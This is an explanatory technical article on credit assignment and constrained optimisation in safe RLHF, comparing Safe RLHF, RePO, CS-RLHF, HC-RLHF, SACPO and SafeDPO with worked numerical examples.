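# Single-step and multi-step credit assignment in safe reinforcement learning from human feedback

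## What are credit assignment, preference feedback and a safety constraint?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on rewards inferred from human judgements of its outputs. It is one of the standard ways to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant, and researchers also use it to train robots and game-playing programs. Safe RLHF methods add a learned measure of harm and train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping that measure under a limit. During training, credit assignment determines how much each action contributed to a later reward or harm.

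Suppose an assistant gives five answers in one conversation. The first four are harmless when read alone, but the fifth contains instructions for something dangerous. Training should discourage the fifth answer, but the second may have led to it, for example if the assistant agreed there to a role-play in which refusing would break character. If training discourages only the fifth answer, the assistant will still have the habit of agreeing to such set-ups. If training discourages all five equally, it also discourages three answers that didn't contribute to the harm. Single-step credit assignment discourages only the fifth, because it judges each answer by its own reward and its own harm. Multi-step credit assignment also counts reward and harm from later in the conversation, so it needs a rule for dividing them among the answers.

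*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. The survey finds that researchers agree on the informal meaning of credit but much less on its mathematical definition.

### What a bandit leaves out

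A *policy* is the rule by which an agent acts: for each situation, it gives the probability of each possible action. The situation is the *state*. In the example, the state is the conversation so far, including the user's latest message, and the *action* is the assistant's next answer. One complete run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the episode, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

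$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, something that happens four answers later counts about 0.66 times as much as it would now, and with $\gamma = 0$, only the present step counts.

In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), taking action $a$ in state $s$ yields a reward and influences the next state $s'$, which is drawn from a distribution $P(s' \mid s, a)$. A *contextual bandit* also has states, actions and rewards, but the next state does not depend on the action, so the distribution becomes $P(s' \mid s)$. An action therefore cannot affect later rewards, and the only credit to assign to it is the reward from its own step. For example, an assistant that answers one question from each of a series of unrelated strangers faces a bandit problem, because a bad answer to one stranger does not change what the next one asks.

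In the usual training set-up for chat models, one prompt from a dataset and one completion make up a whole episode, and the completion does not determine the next prompt (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In a real conversation, a model's reply can affect what the user says next.

Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the MDP case with a toy problem in which an agent chooses between two actions in every state and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches a particular square. Only the first choice affects whether it gets there. Single-step credit would reinforce the move that collected the reward, even though that move made no difference.

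### Value, advantage and the critic's forecast

The *value function* $V(s)$ is the return that the policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation given that the agent first takes action $a$. Their difference is the *advantage*:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. If a cost that measures harm replaces the reward, a positive advantage means that the action leads to more harm than usual, so training should lower its probability.

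If somebody knew the cost advantage of each of the five answers, the opening question would be settled. Nobody does, so the training algorithm has to estimate it, and it has two kinds of evidence. One is what actually happened later in the episode. The other is the forecast of a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict $V$. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, blends the two:

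$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma w)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each $\delta$ is the change in the forecast over one step, including that step's reward. The parameter $w$ runs from 0 to 1. Most papers write it as $\lambda$, which is also the usual letter for the Lagrange multiplier below. At $w = 0$, only the first $\delta$ remains, and the estimate relies entirely on the critic for later rewards. At $w = 1$, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the observed return minus $V(s_t)$.

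As a made-up example with the five answers, suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 1, $\gamma = 1$, and the critic predicts the harm still to come.

| Answer | Forecast before it | Its own cost | Blame, $w=0$ | Blame, $w=0.5$ | Blame, $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.90 |
| 2 (agrees to the role-play) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
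| 4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 (harmful) | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At $w = 0$, the blame goes to answer 2, which raised the forecast from 0.10 to 0.60, and to answer 5, which turned a 60% risk of harm into actual harm. At $w = 1$, answer 1 gets as much blame as answer 2, although it changed nothing. This error averages out over many conversations, because the same opening leads to harm one time in ten and answer 1 receives −0.10 in the other nine cases, making its average blame zero. However, it takes many conversations to average out the noise, which gets worse as episodes get longer.

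The low-noise end has its own weakness, which is that the critic may be wrong. Suppose it never learned that role-play is risky and goes on forecasting 0.10 until the last answer. Then $w = 0$ puts 0.90 on answer 5 and nothing on answer 2. Multi-step credit has collapsed back into single-step credit, with a formula that looks as far-sighted as before. (At $w = 1$, answer 2 would still get its 0.90.)

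$w$ trades variance against bias, and Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse. More data averages noise away, but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy however much data there is. They also distinguish $w$ from $\gamma$. Lowering $w$ introduces bias only if the critic is inaccurate, whereas lowering $\gamma$ introduces bias even with an accurate critic, because effects that arrive much later than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps (100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$), including harm, then count for very little.

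### From comparisons to scores

So far the rewards and costs have simply been there. In RLHF they have to come from people, and people are better at saying which of two things they prefer than at giving either a number. The *Bradley-Terry model* connects the two. It supposes that each item has a hidden score $r$ and that a judge prefers item A to item B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

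If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 0.5. The probability for the higher-scoring answer is about 0.73 when the scores differ by 1, and about 0.95 when they differ by 3. A *reward model* is a network trained to give scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. A *cost model* for harm can be trained the same way, using comparisons in which people pick the more harmful of two answers.

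For language models, the scored item is normally a whole answer, but the method began with video clips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Their reward model gave each step in a clip a reward, and the sum of these rewards was the clip's Bradley-Terry score. They allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because human raters still make mistakes when one clip is far better.

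Summing rewards over a clip leaves a credit assignment problem, because the rater picks the better clip without indicating which moment made it better. The network has to divide each total among single steps in a way that fits thousands of these choices. The sum is also undiscounted, so the model assumes the rater doesn't care when in the clip something happened. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), each comparison is between clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds of play. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on robot navigation, still sums per-step rewards over a clip and applies Bradley-Terry to the totals. It also asks raters for the reason behind each choice, which gives the model a little more information.

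Comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the score scale, which matters more for safety than for helpfulness. Only differences in score enter the formula, as Lambert points out, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. This is harmless for a reward, because training depends only on which answers score higher. But a limit such as "keep the harm score below zero" has no meaning until something other than comparisons sets the zero point.

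### A limit and its price

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is an MDP in which every step yields a cost $c$ as well as a reward $r$. Write $J_r$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, $J_c$ for its expected cumulative cost, and $d$ for the limit. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

If each harmful answer has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, $d = 0.05$ allows an average of one harmful answer in twenty conversations. Because the limit applies only to the average, a policy can meet it and still give five harmful answers in a row in one of every hundred conversations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists the expected-cost limit among the most popular of seven common formulations, several of which are stricter.

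The usual way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on cost. The *Lagrangian* folds the limit into the objective:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ sets how many units of reward are subtracted for each unit of cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers it, to a minimum of zero, while the policy meets the limit, so that the model does not give up helpfulness for safety that the limit doesn't require. This approach is popular partly because, for any fixed $\lambda$, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can work on the single reward $r - \lambda c$. Wachi and colleagues note that this is possible if reward and cost share a discount factor, because the value of a weighted sum of the two is then the weighted sum of their values. Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues,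 2023) applies this approach to language models.

The same arithmetic applies to advantages. Suppose that $\lambda = 2$ and that answer 2 has a reward advantage of +0.6 because users enjoy role-play. With the cost advantage of 0.50 from the table, the combined signal is $0.6 - 2 \times 0.50 = -0.4$, and training makes the agreement less likely. Under single-step credit, answer 2 has no cost of its own, so its cost advantage is zero, the signal stays at +0.6, and training makes the agreement more likely. Raising $\lambda$ does not change this, because $\lambda$ is multiplied by zero.

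### Tokens, turns and actions

So far, a "step" has meant a whole answer, but it can also mean a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. An algorithm can treat each token a language model writes as an action, with the prompt plus the text so far as the state. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and distinguishes this token-level view from one in which each action is a complete response and the environment replies between responses.

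Within a single answer, credit assignment means working out which parts of the text led to its score. The smallest parts are tokens. An answer may have about 500 of them for an easy mathematics problem and more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. Credit can also be assigned to intermediate units, such as a single step of reasoning.

*Turns within a dialogue.* A turn is one user message and the model's answer. The five-answer example is at this scale. Between one action and the next, the user can react to what the model just wrote.

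*Actions of an agent or robot.* A software agent's action might be a search, a file edit or a payment. Zhang says an agent typically takes from 10 to more than 100 such steps, and cites one set-up for a software-engineering benchmark with about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens per task. A robot's actions are motor commands, sent many times a second, and involve no text.

When a language model acts as an agent, each of its actions consists of many tokens. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) therefore splits credit assignment into how much credit an action deserves and how to spread that credit over its tokens. Standard methods do neither. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, compares several attempts at one task and gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. As a result, Zhang notes, one wrong tool call at the third step gets the same penalty as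 each of the dozens of correct actions after it. A reward that arrives only at the end can also give the last step too much credit or important earlier steps too little, according to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025).

*VETTA* (2026) gives a worked example of assigning credit to both actions and tokens. In a simulated household, an agent has to look at a book under a desk lamp. It walks to the desk, picks up the book and switches on the lamp, and these three actions receive advantages of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875. The method then redistributes credit among the tokens in each response without changing the average. In the last action, the word "desklamp" gets 0.421 more than the action's advantage, and in the second, the word "from" gets 0.695 less. The example is a single successful run chosen to illustrate the method, and it does not establish whether "from"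 deserved less credit.

For agents, it can be impossible to tell from the record alone whether an action helped, because part of the state is hidden, for instance on a web server. Zhang constructs a case in which the same log of text, actions and rewards fits two different worlds, one where the action helped and one where it hurt. No estimator that uses only the log can distinguish them. One could settle the question by restoring the exact situation before the action, trying a different action, and comparing the outcomes. This is easy in a simulator but generally impossible with a live user.

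## How does constrained RLHF limit harmful answers?

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method that most later work on constrained RLHF copies or corrects. It applies the CMDP from the last section to a chat model, using learned scores for helpfulness and harm.

### Two judgements on every answer

The method begins with labels from crowdworkers, who read a question and an answer together and marked the pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech to child abuse. They then compared two answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide which mattered more. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how to become a serial killer, and workers rank a refusal that mentions the legal risks as more harmless and a well-organised answer that complies as more helpful.

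When workers judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. They still disagreed on about a third of comparisons, and that noise carries into both scores.

The reward model $R$ learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness comparisons and also from the safe/unsafe labels, which supply the zero point that comparisons can't. For each pair, it minimises

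$$-\log\sigma(C_w - C_l)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_w C_w)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

Here $C_w$ and $C_l$ are the costs of the more and the less harmful answer, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term comes from the Bradley-Terry model. The other two compare each answer with a virtual answer that sits exactly on the border between safe and harmful and has cost 0. Labelling a real answer harmful amounts to judging it more harmful than the virtual one, which has probability $\sigma(C - 0)$ under Bradley-Terry. An answer with cost 2 therefore has a predicted 88% chance of being labelled harmful. If it is labelled safe instead, its label term is $-\ln 0.12 \approx 2.1$, and training pushes its cost down strongly.

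On test data, the first round's cost model put 95.62% of answers on the correct side of zero, the threshold that the whole method depends on. The cost models from the second and third rounds did so for only about 85% of answers, perhaps because the prompts had become harder by then.

### From every answer to the average answer

The limit that Dai and colleagues started from was strict: $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt $x$ and every answer $y$ that the model might give. Reinforcement learning works from samples and has no direct way to guarantee this for all possible answers, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

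$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d$$

As before, $d$ is the limit (the paper writes it with the opposite sign). It was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The Lagrangian turns this into a min-max problem over the model's parameters $\theta$ and the multiplier:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)\Big]$$

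If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket grows without bound as λ rises, so only policies that meet the limit can solve the problem. In practice, training alternates between the two variables, with a small step on the model and then a small step on λ:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)$$

The algorithm estimates $\mathbb{E}[C]$ with a moving average of recent cost scores. The paper's settings for the second round are λ = 0.5, α = 0.04 and a limit of −3. If the average cost score is 2, it is 5 over the limit, so $\ln\lambda$ rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.1, and λ goes from 0.5 to about 0.55. If the average later drops to −4, which is 1 under the limit, λ falls to 0.54.

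Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive but makes the step size depend on λ. At λ = 2, the same excess of 5 would raise λ by 49%, to 2.98, in one update, while at λ = 0.05 it would raise λ by only 1%. If λ has shrunk during a long safe period, it therefore rises slowly when harm returns. It can also oscillate around the limit.

### What arrives at each token

Dai and colleagues trained the policy with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. PPO updates the model token by token, but $R$ and $C$ score only finished answers. According to their appendix, the last token receives all of $R$ and $C$, and every other token receives a reward and cost of 0. GAE then estimates a reward advantage and a cost advantage for each token. The set-up still amounts to a bandit because each answer is scored only as a whole.

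One signal does arrive at every token. To keep the model from drifting too far in pursuit of a good score, training charges it for departing from a *reference model*, a frozen copy from the start of the round. This is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty*. If $k_t$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for token $t$ and the reference model's, then half of the charge reduces the reward and half increases the cost:

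$$\hat r_t = r_t - \tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t, \qquad \hat c_t = c_t + \tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t$$

The split looks odd until one combines the two signals. PPO weights reward by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which gives

$$\frac{\hat r_t - \lambda \hat c_t}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r_t - \lambda c_t}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}k_t$$

λ has cancelled from the last term, so the charge for drift is the same at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 50. If the whole charge sat in the reward, a rising λ would weaken it. With the paper's β of 0.1, making a token twice as likely as the reference model does costs about 0.035.

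### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The experiment began with Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model that often gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model by hand and added the prompts that worked. By the crowdworkers' labels, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps mean winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

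The whole pipeline, including the extra data, the attack prompts and the tighter limit, produced the fall to 2.45%. A more direct test of the adaptive multiplier compared it with seven fixed weights on cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). With GPT-4 as judge, the weights of 0.5 and below and those of 5 and above improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. This is decent evidence that adjusting λ during training saves a lot of tuning. It is weaker evidence that no fixed weight would work as well, because a weight fixed at the value where λ settles would target the same trade-off, and the seven weights tested may not include that value.

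### How an average hides harm

Suppose half of all prompts are ordinary and get answers with a cost of −3, while the other half are risky and get answers with a cost of +2. The average is −0.5, so a limit of 0 is met and λ falls, even though every risky prompt gets a harmful answer. The cost term doesn't make training prioritise the risky half either, because lowering the cost of an ordinary answer from −3 to −4 reduces the average as much as lowering the cost of a risky one from 2 to 1. The average would exceed a limit of −3, but if the ordinary answers had a cost of −10, the average would be −4 and would meet that limit despite the same harmful answers.

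The problem arises because the learned cost can be negative, with no lower limit, so very harmless answers can cancel out harmful ones in the average. If a harmful answer had a cost of 1 and a harmless one 0, as in the last section's examples, nothing could offset the harmful answers, and half the answers being harmful would give an average of 0.5.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They took a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and found that further training under a limit on average cost did not make it safer. In a milder case, the released Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −12.50 on their test prompts, yet 9.4% of its answers scored as harmful. When they ran Safe RLHF on a newer model,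 Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was −6.92 and 23% of answers scored as harmful.

Their method, *rectified policy optimisation* (RePO), restores the limit on every answer. It replaces the cost $C$ in the penalty with $\max(C, 0)$, so harmless answers count as zero however negative their score. In the half-and-half example, the penalised average is now +1 instead of −0.5. That average can reach zero only when no answer has a positive cost. In each batch, RePO trains on the answers with $C \le 0$ for helpfulness alone and on the rest for a weighted mix of helpfulness and lower cost. λ never falls, and it grows with the average violation up to a preset cap. Because of the cap, RePO penalises violations heavily but can't guarantee that every answer meets the limit.

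Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the two-stage method from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024).

| Starting model | Training | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
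| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | instruction tuning only | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The cost-model column favors RePO because the same cost model supplied its training signal. GPT-4 is the more independent judge, and it also ranked RePO first on a largely different set of prompts, though it rated only about 70% of RePO's answers safe. The Llama rows give the fairer comparison because Peng and colleagues trained all the Llama models themselves, but used other teams' released models for Alpaca-7B. On Llama, GPT-4 rated 68.60% of RePO's answers safe, compared with 45.91% for Safe RLHF.

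However, rectification makes RePO more dependent on the cost model's accuracy around zero. If the cost model wrongly gives a harmless answer a score of +2, RePO counts it as a violation that nothing offsets, which permanently raises λ.

### Can the cost model be trusted?

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (CS-RLHF), one of the main criticisms Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) make of Safe RLHF is that its cost model is inaccurate. They report that the model's scores depend more on alarming words than on meaning. In one example, a user wanted to get sensitive information out of government databases, and the answer was a flat refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". The cost model scored the refusal as unsafe. On XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only sound bad, the cost model scored 0.32 on CS-RLHF's answers, while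 human reviewers scored 0.92.

The problem's severity seems to depend heavily on the prompts. Peng and colleagues found that the released cost model rated 90.58% of Safe RLHF's answers safe. On 1,000 prompts that Pandit and colleagues drew from their own test set, the figure was 9.4%, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 of the answers to those prompts were safe.

They also offer a structural explanation. A prompt with $k$ answers has $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero merely because other safe answers are safer. But this requires counting each label once. In Dai and colleagues' printed loss, every pair includes both of its labels, so five answers produce 10 comparison terms and 20 label terms. If scores could move freely under that loss, no answer would score above zero in a set where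 every answer is labelled safe. The keyword evidence does not depend on this argument.

CS-RLHF's own cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 prompt-answer pairs that people had labelled safe or unsafe, without any comparisons. It scored 0.96 on the same XSTest answers. Dai and colleagues had tried a plain safety classifier as the cost signal and found it much less effective at reducing harm than their combined loss. The two results conflict but come from different data, so it's still unclear whether comparisons help or hurt a cost model.

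CS-RLHF also drops the adaptive multiplier in favour of a fixed penalty:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\, 0\big)$$

This penalty resembles RePO's but rectifies the average instead of each answer. In the half-and-half example, with a limit of 0, RePO's penalty is λ × 1 and this one is zero. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety in expectation and not per sample. They prove that a large enough fixed λ keeps the excess over the limit below any chosen ε, but a smaller ε requires a larger λ. In practice, they picked a moderate value by trial.

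The cost model in CS-RLHF reduces masking because its scores lie between 0 and 1, so harmless answers can't offset harmful ones with negative scores. If the average score is limited to 0.1, at most 20% of answers can score 0.5 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average over the limit.

Human judges compared the trained models on 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). For harmlessness, they preferred CS-RLHF in 677 cases and Safe RLHF in 455, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, they preferred CS-RLHF by 602 to 503. The harmlessness comparison with SACPO was close to even, at 554 to 509. CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

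### A margin for error

Even when an average is the right thing to limit, training only estimates it. A policy may stay within the limit on its training prompts but exceed it on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, HC-RLHF, to address this. During training, HC-RLHF limits a deliberately pessimistic cost, which is the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. After training, it tests the model on held-out prompts and computes an upper bound on the true average. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

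Suppose the limit is 0 and 4,000 held-out answers have an average cost of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 3. For a 10% chance of error, the upper bound is

$$-0.05 + 1.28 \times \frac{3}{\sqrt{4000}} \approx +0.01$$

so the model fails, although its measured average meets the limit. Now take the half-and-half model from earlier, with its average of −0.5 and standard deviation of 2.5. Its upper bound is about −0.45, and it passes comfortably while giving a harmful answer to every risky prompt. The pessimistic cost used in training would put up more resistance, since it penalises the spread between −3 and +2, but the final test checks only the average.

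The guarantee covers only the average score from the learned cost model, and it holds only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge the condition on prompts. The cost score is also harder to interpret than it looks, because their model is trained only on comparisons, without the label terms that Dai and colleagues had added to the loss. Comparisons alone do not determine where zero falls on the cost scale, so a certified average below zero does not by itself mean that the typical answer is harmless.

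In 30 trials on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. The target was a failure rate of at most 10%, and if the true rate had been exactly 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would have been about 4%. A second experiment tested five settings of the limit, tightening it from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met the first three and missed −9 and −12, but each setting was run only once. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts and preferred HC-RLHF's by 55 to 30 for helpfulness and 46 to 29 for harmlessness.

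### Training without a cost model

All of the training so far needs a language model that keeps generating answers, plus separate networks to score them. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) avoids this by training the policy $\pi$ on a fixed set of compared pairs. For a prompt with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

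This raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the reference model and lowers that of the rejected one.

SACPO, an early method for adding safety to DPO, runs DPO first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. It can do this in two stages because the best policy for a given harm weight λ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(R - \lambda C)/\beta}$, and the exponential splits into a helpfulness factor and a harm factor that can be applied in turn. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) explains that in the second stage the helpful model becomes the reference and β/λ replaces β, so a higher λ lets the policy move further from the helpful model. The SACPO paper reported better results than Safe RLHF, but by GPT-4's safety verdicts in the table above, SACPO is ahead for one starting model and well behind for the other. Also in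 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed one-shot dualisation, which calculates λ before training and then trains once with that weight. Peng and colleagues class both methods among those that limit only average harm.

SafeDPO returns to the limit on every answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, treat a harmful answer as having a reward of minus infinity. The best policy then gives every harmful answer a probability of zero and ranks the safe ones by helpfulness. To train towards it, they edit the helpfulness comparisons using the safe/unsafe labels:

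- if the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is;
- if the preferred answer is harmful and the other safe, the two swap places;
- if both are harmful, the pair is dropped.

Ordinary DPO then trains the model on the edited pairs. An extra setting, the margin Δ, increases the gap between safe and harmful answers needed for a low loss. If the current gap is 1, the loss without a margin gives the correct ordering a probability of 73%. Setting Δ = 2 lowers that probability to 27% and makes the gradient nearly three times as large. *BSO* (2026) calls the margin a heuristic because it isn't derived from the objective, which is compatible with Kim and colleagues' proof that the margin leaves the best policy unchanged.

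The proof that harmful answers get zero probability applies to the ideal solution, and it assumes correct labels and a reference model that can give a safe answer to every prompt. In practice, the number of training pairs is limited, and prompts where both sampled answers were harmful contribute nothing to training, though they may well be the prompts where training is most needed. Kim and colleagues report a substantial gain in safety with competitive helpfulness for models of up to 13 billion parameters, using a public dataset of about 27,000 training pairs from the Safe RLHF project.

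### One prompt, one answer, one cost

These methods all learn from a prompt, a complete answer, and a judgement of how harmful that answer is. Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn conversations as a limitation and say their work could be extended to longer ones. *Suan* (2026) still describes safety data in this form, as a prompt with two answers and a safety flag for each.

The prompt can include earlier turns, so a cost model can in principle score an answer in context, but the score doesn't account for what comes after the answer. The successful attacks that Dai and colleagues collected included role-play. In their example, one prompt contained both the role and the harmful request, and the harm appeared in the answer to that prompt, where the cost model could score it.

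In the last section's five-answer conversation, the second answer only agrees to play a role, so a rater would probably label it safe. RePO would then train the model on that answer for helpfulness alone. SafeDPO would keep it as the preferred answer if people found it more helpful than the alternative. In HC-RLHF, a low cost for that answer would lower the average cost and help the model pass the safety test.

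## Why is a whole answer treated as a single action?

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so each token could count as an action with its own reward and cost. The methods in the last section instead give the finished answer one reward and one cost, mainly because raters indicate which answer they prefer but not which words made the difference. The reward model therefore only learns to score complete texts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a reward model trained only on the score at the token that ends an answer. An answer without that token has no defined score, so it gets a fixed −1. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a harsher penalty of about −10.

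The single-action view also suits the way a model writes. After each token, the new state is just the old text plus that token. No user or tool adds information before the answer ends, so choosing 300 tokens in sequence amounts to choosing one text of 300 tokens.

RLHF for language models also usually applies no discount (γ = 1), so every token in an answer receives the full final reward. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 500-token answer would receive less than 1% of it.

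### From translation ratings to InstructGPT

The name "bandit" comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler who pulls one arm sees what it pays but learns nothing about the others. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) applied this idea to translation. The system produced one translation, received one score for it, and never saw a correct version. The score came from a simulated user and was computed with BLEU, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation. With this feedback, a system trained on a different type of text improved from 0.258 to 0.271 BLEU. A system trained on the right type of text reached 0.285, so the single scores closed a little under half of the gap.

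*Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) extended the approach to neural networks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017), Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber described the same task both as a bandit problem with one rating per translation and as an MDP in which each word is an action. They also pointed out that a rating provides little information, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about 10<sup>94</sup> possible translations and the system tries only one.

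OpenAI researchers then brought human comparisons to general language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used 5,000 comparisons to change a model's style and 60,000 to teach it to summarise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the reward applied to the entire summary, although each token was a time step, and the discount factor was 1. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, was the first of the three to use the term "bandit". It describes a "bandit environment which presents a random customer prompt and expects a response" and then ends the episode, but the researchers trained the models with PPO, an algorithm built for MDPs, and applied it over tokens with a critic and a KL penalty at each one.

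### Why the two views agree

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the answer. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected return. The simplest estimator, REINFORCE, multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the return that followed it, minus a *baseline* $b$. The baseline is a reference level, such as the average reward for that prompt. With tokens as actions, one sampled answer gives

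$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (G_t - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the only reward is $R$ at the end and γ = 1, the return $G_t$ equals $R$ at every token. The bracket is then the same for all tokens and moves outside the sum:

$$(R - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = (R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

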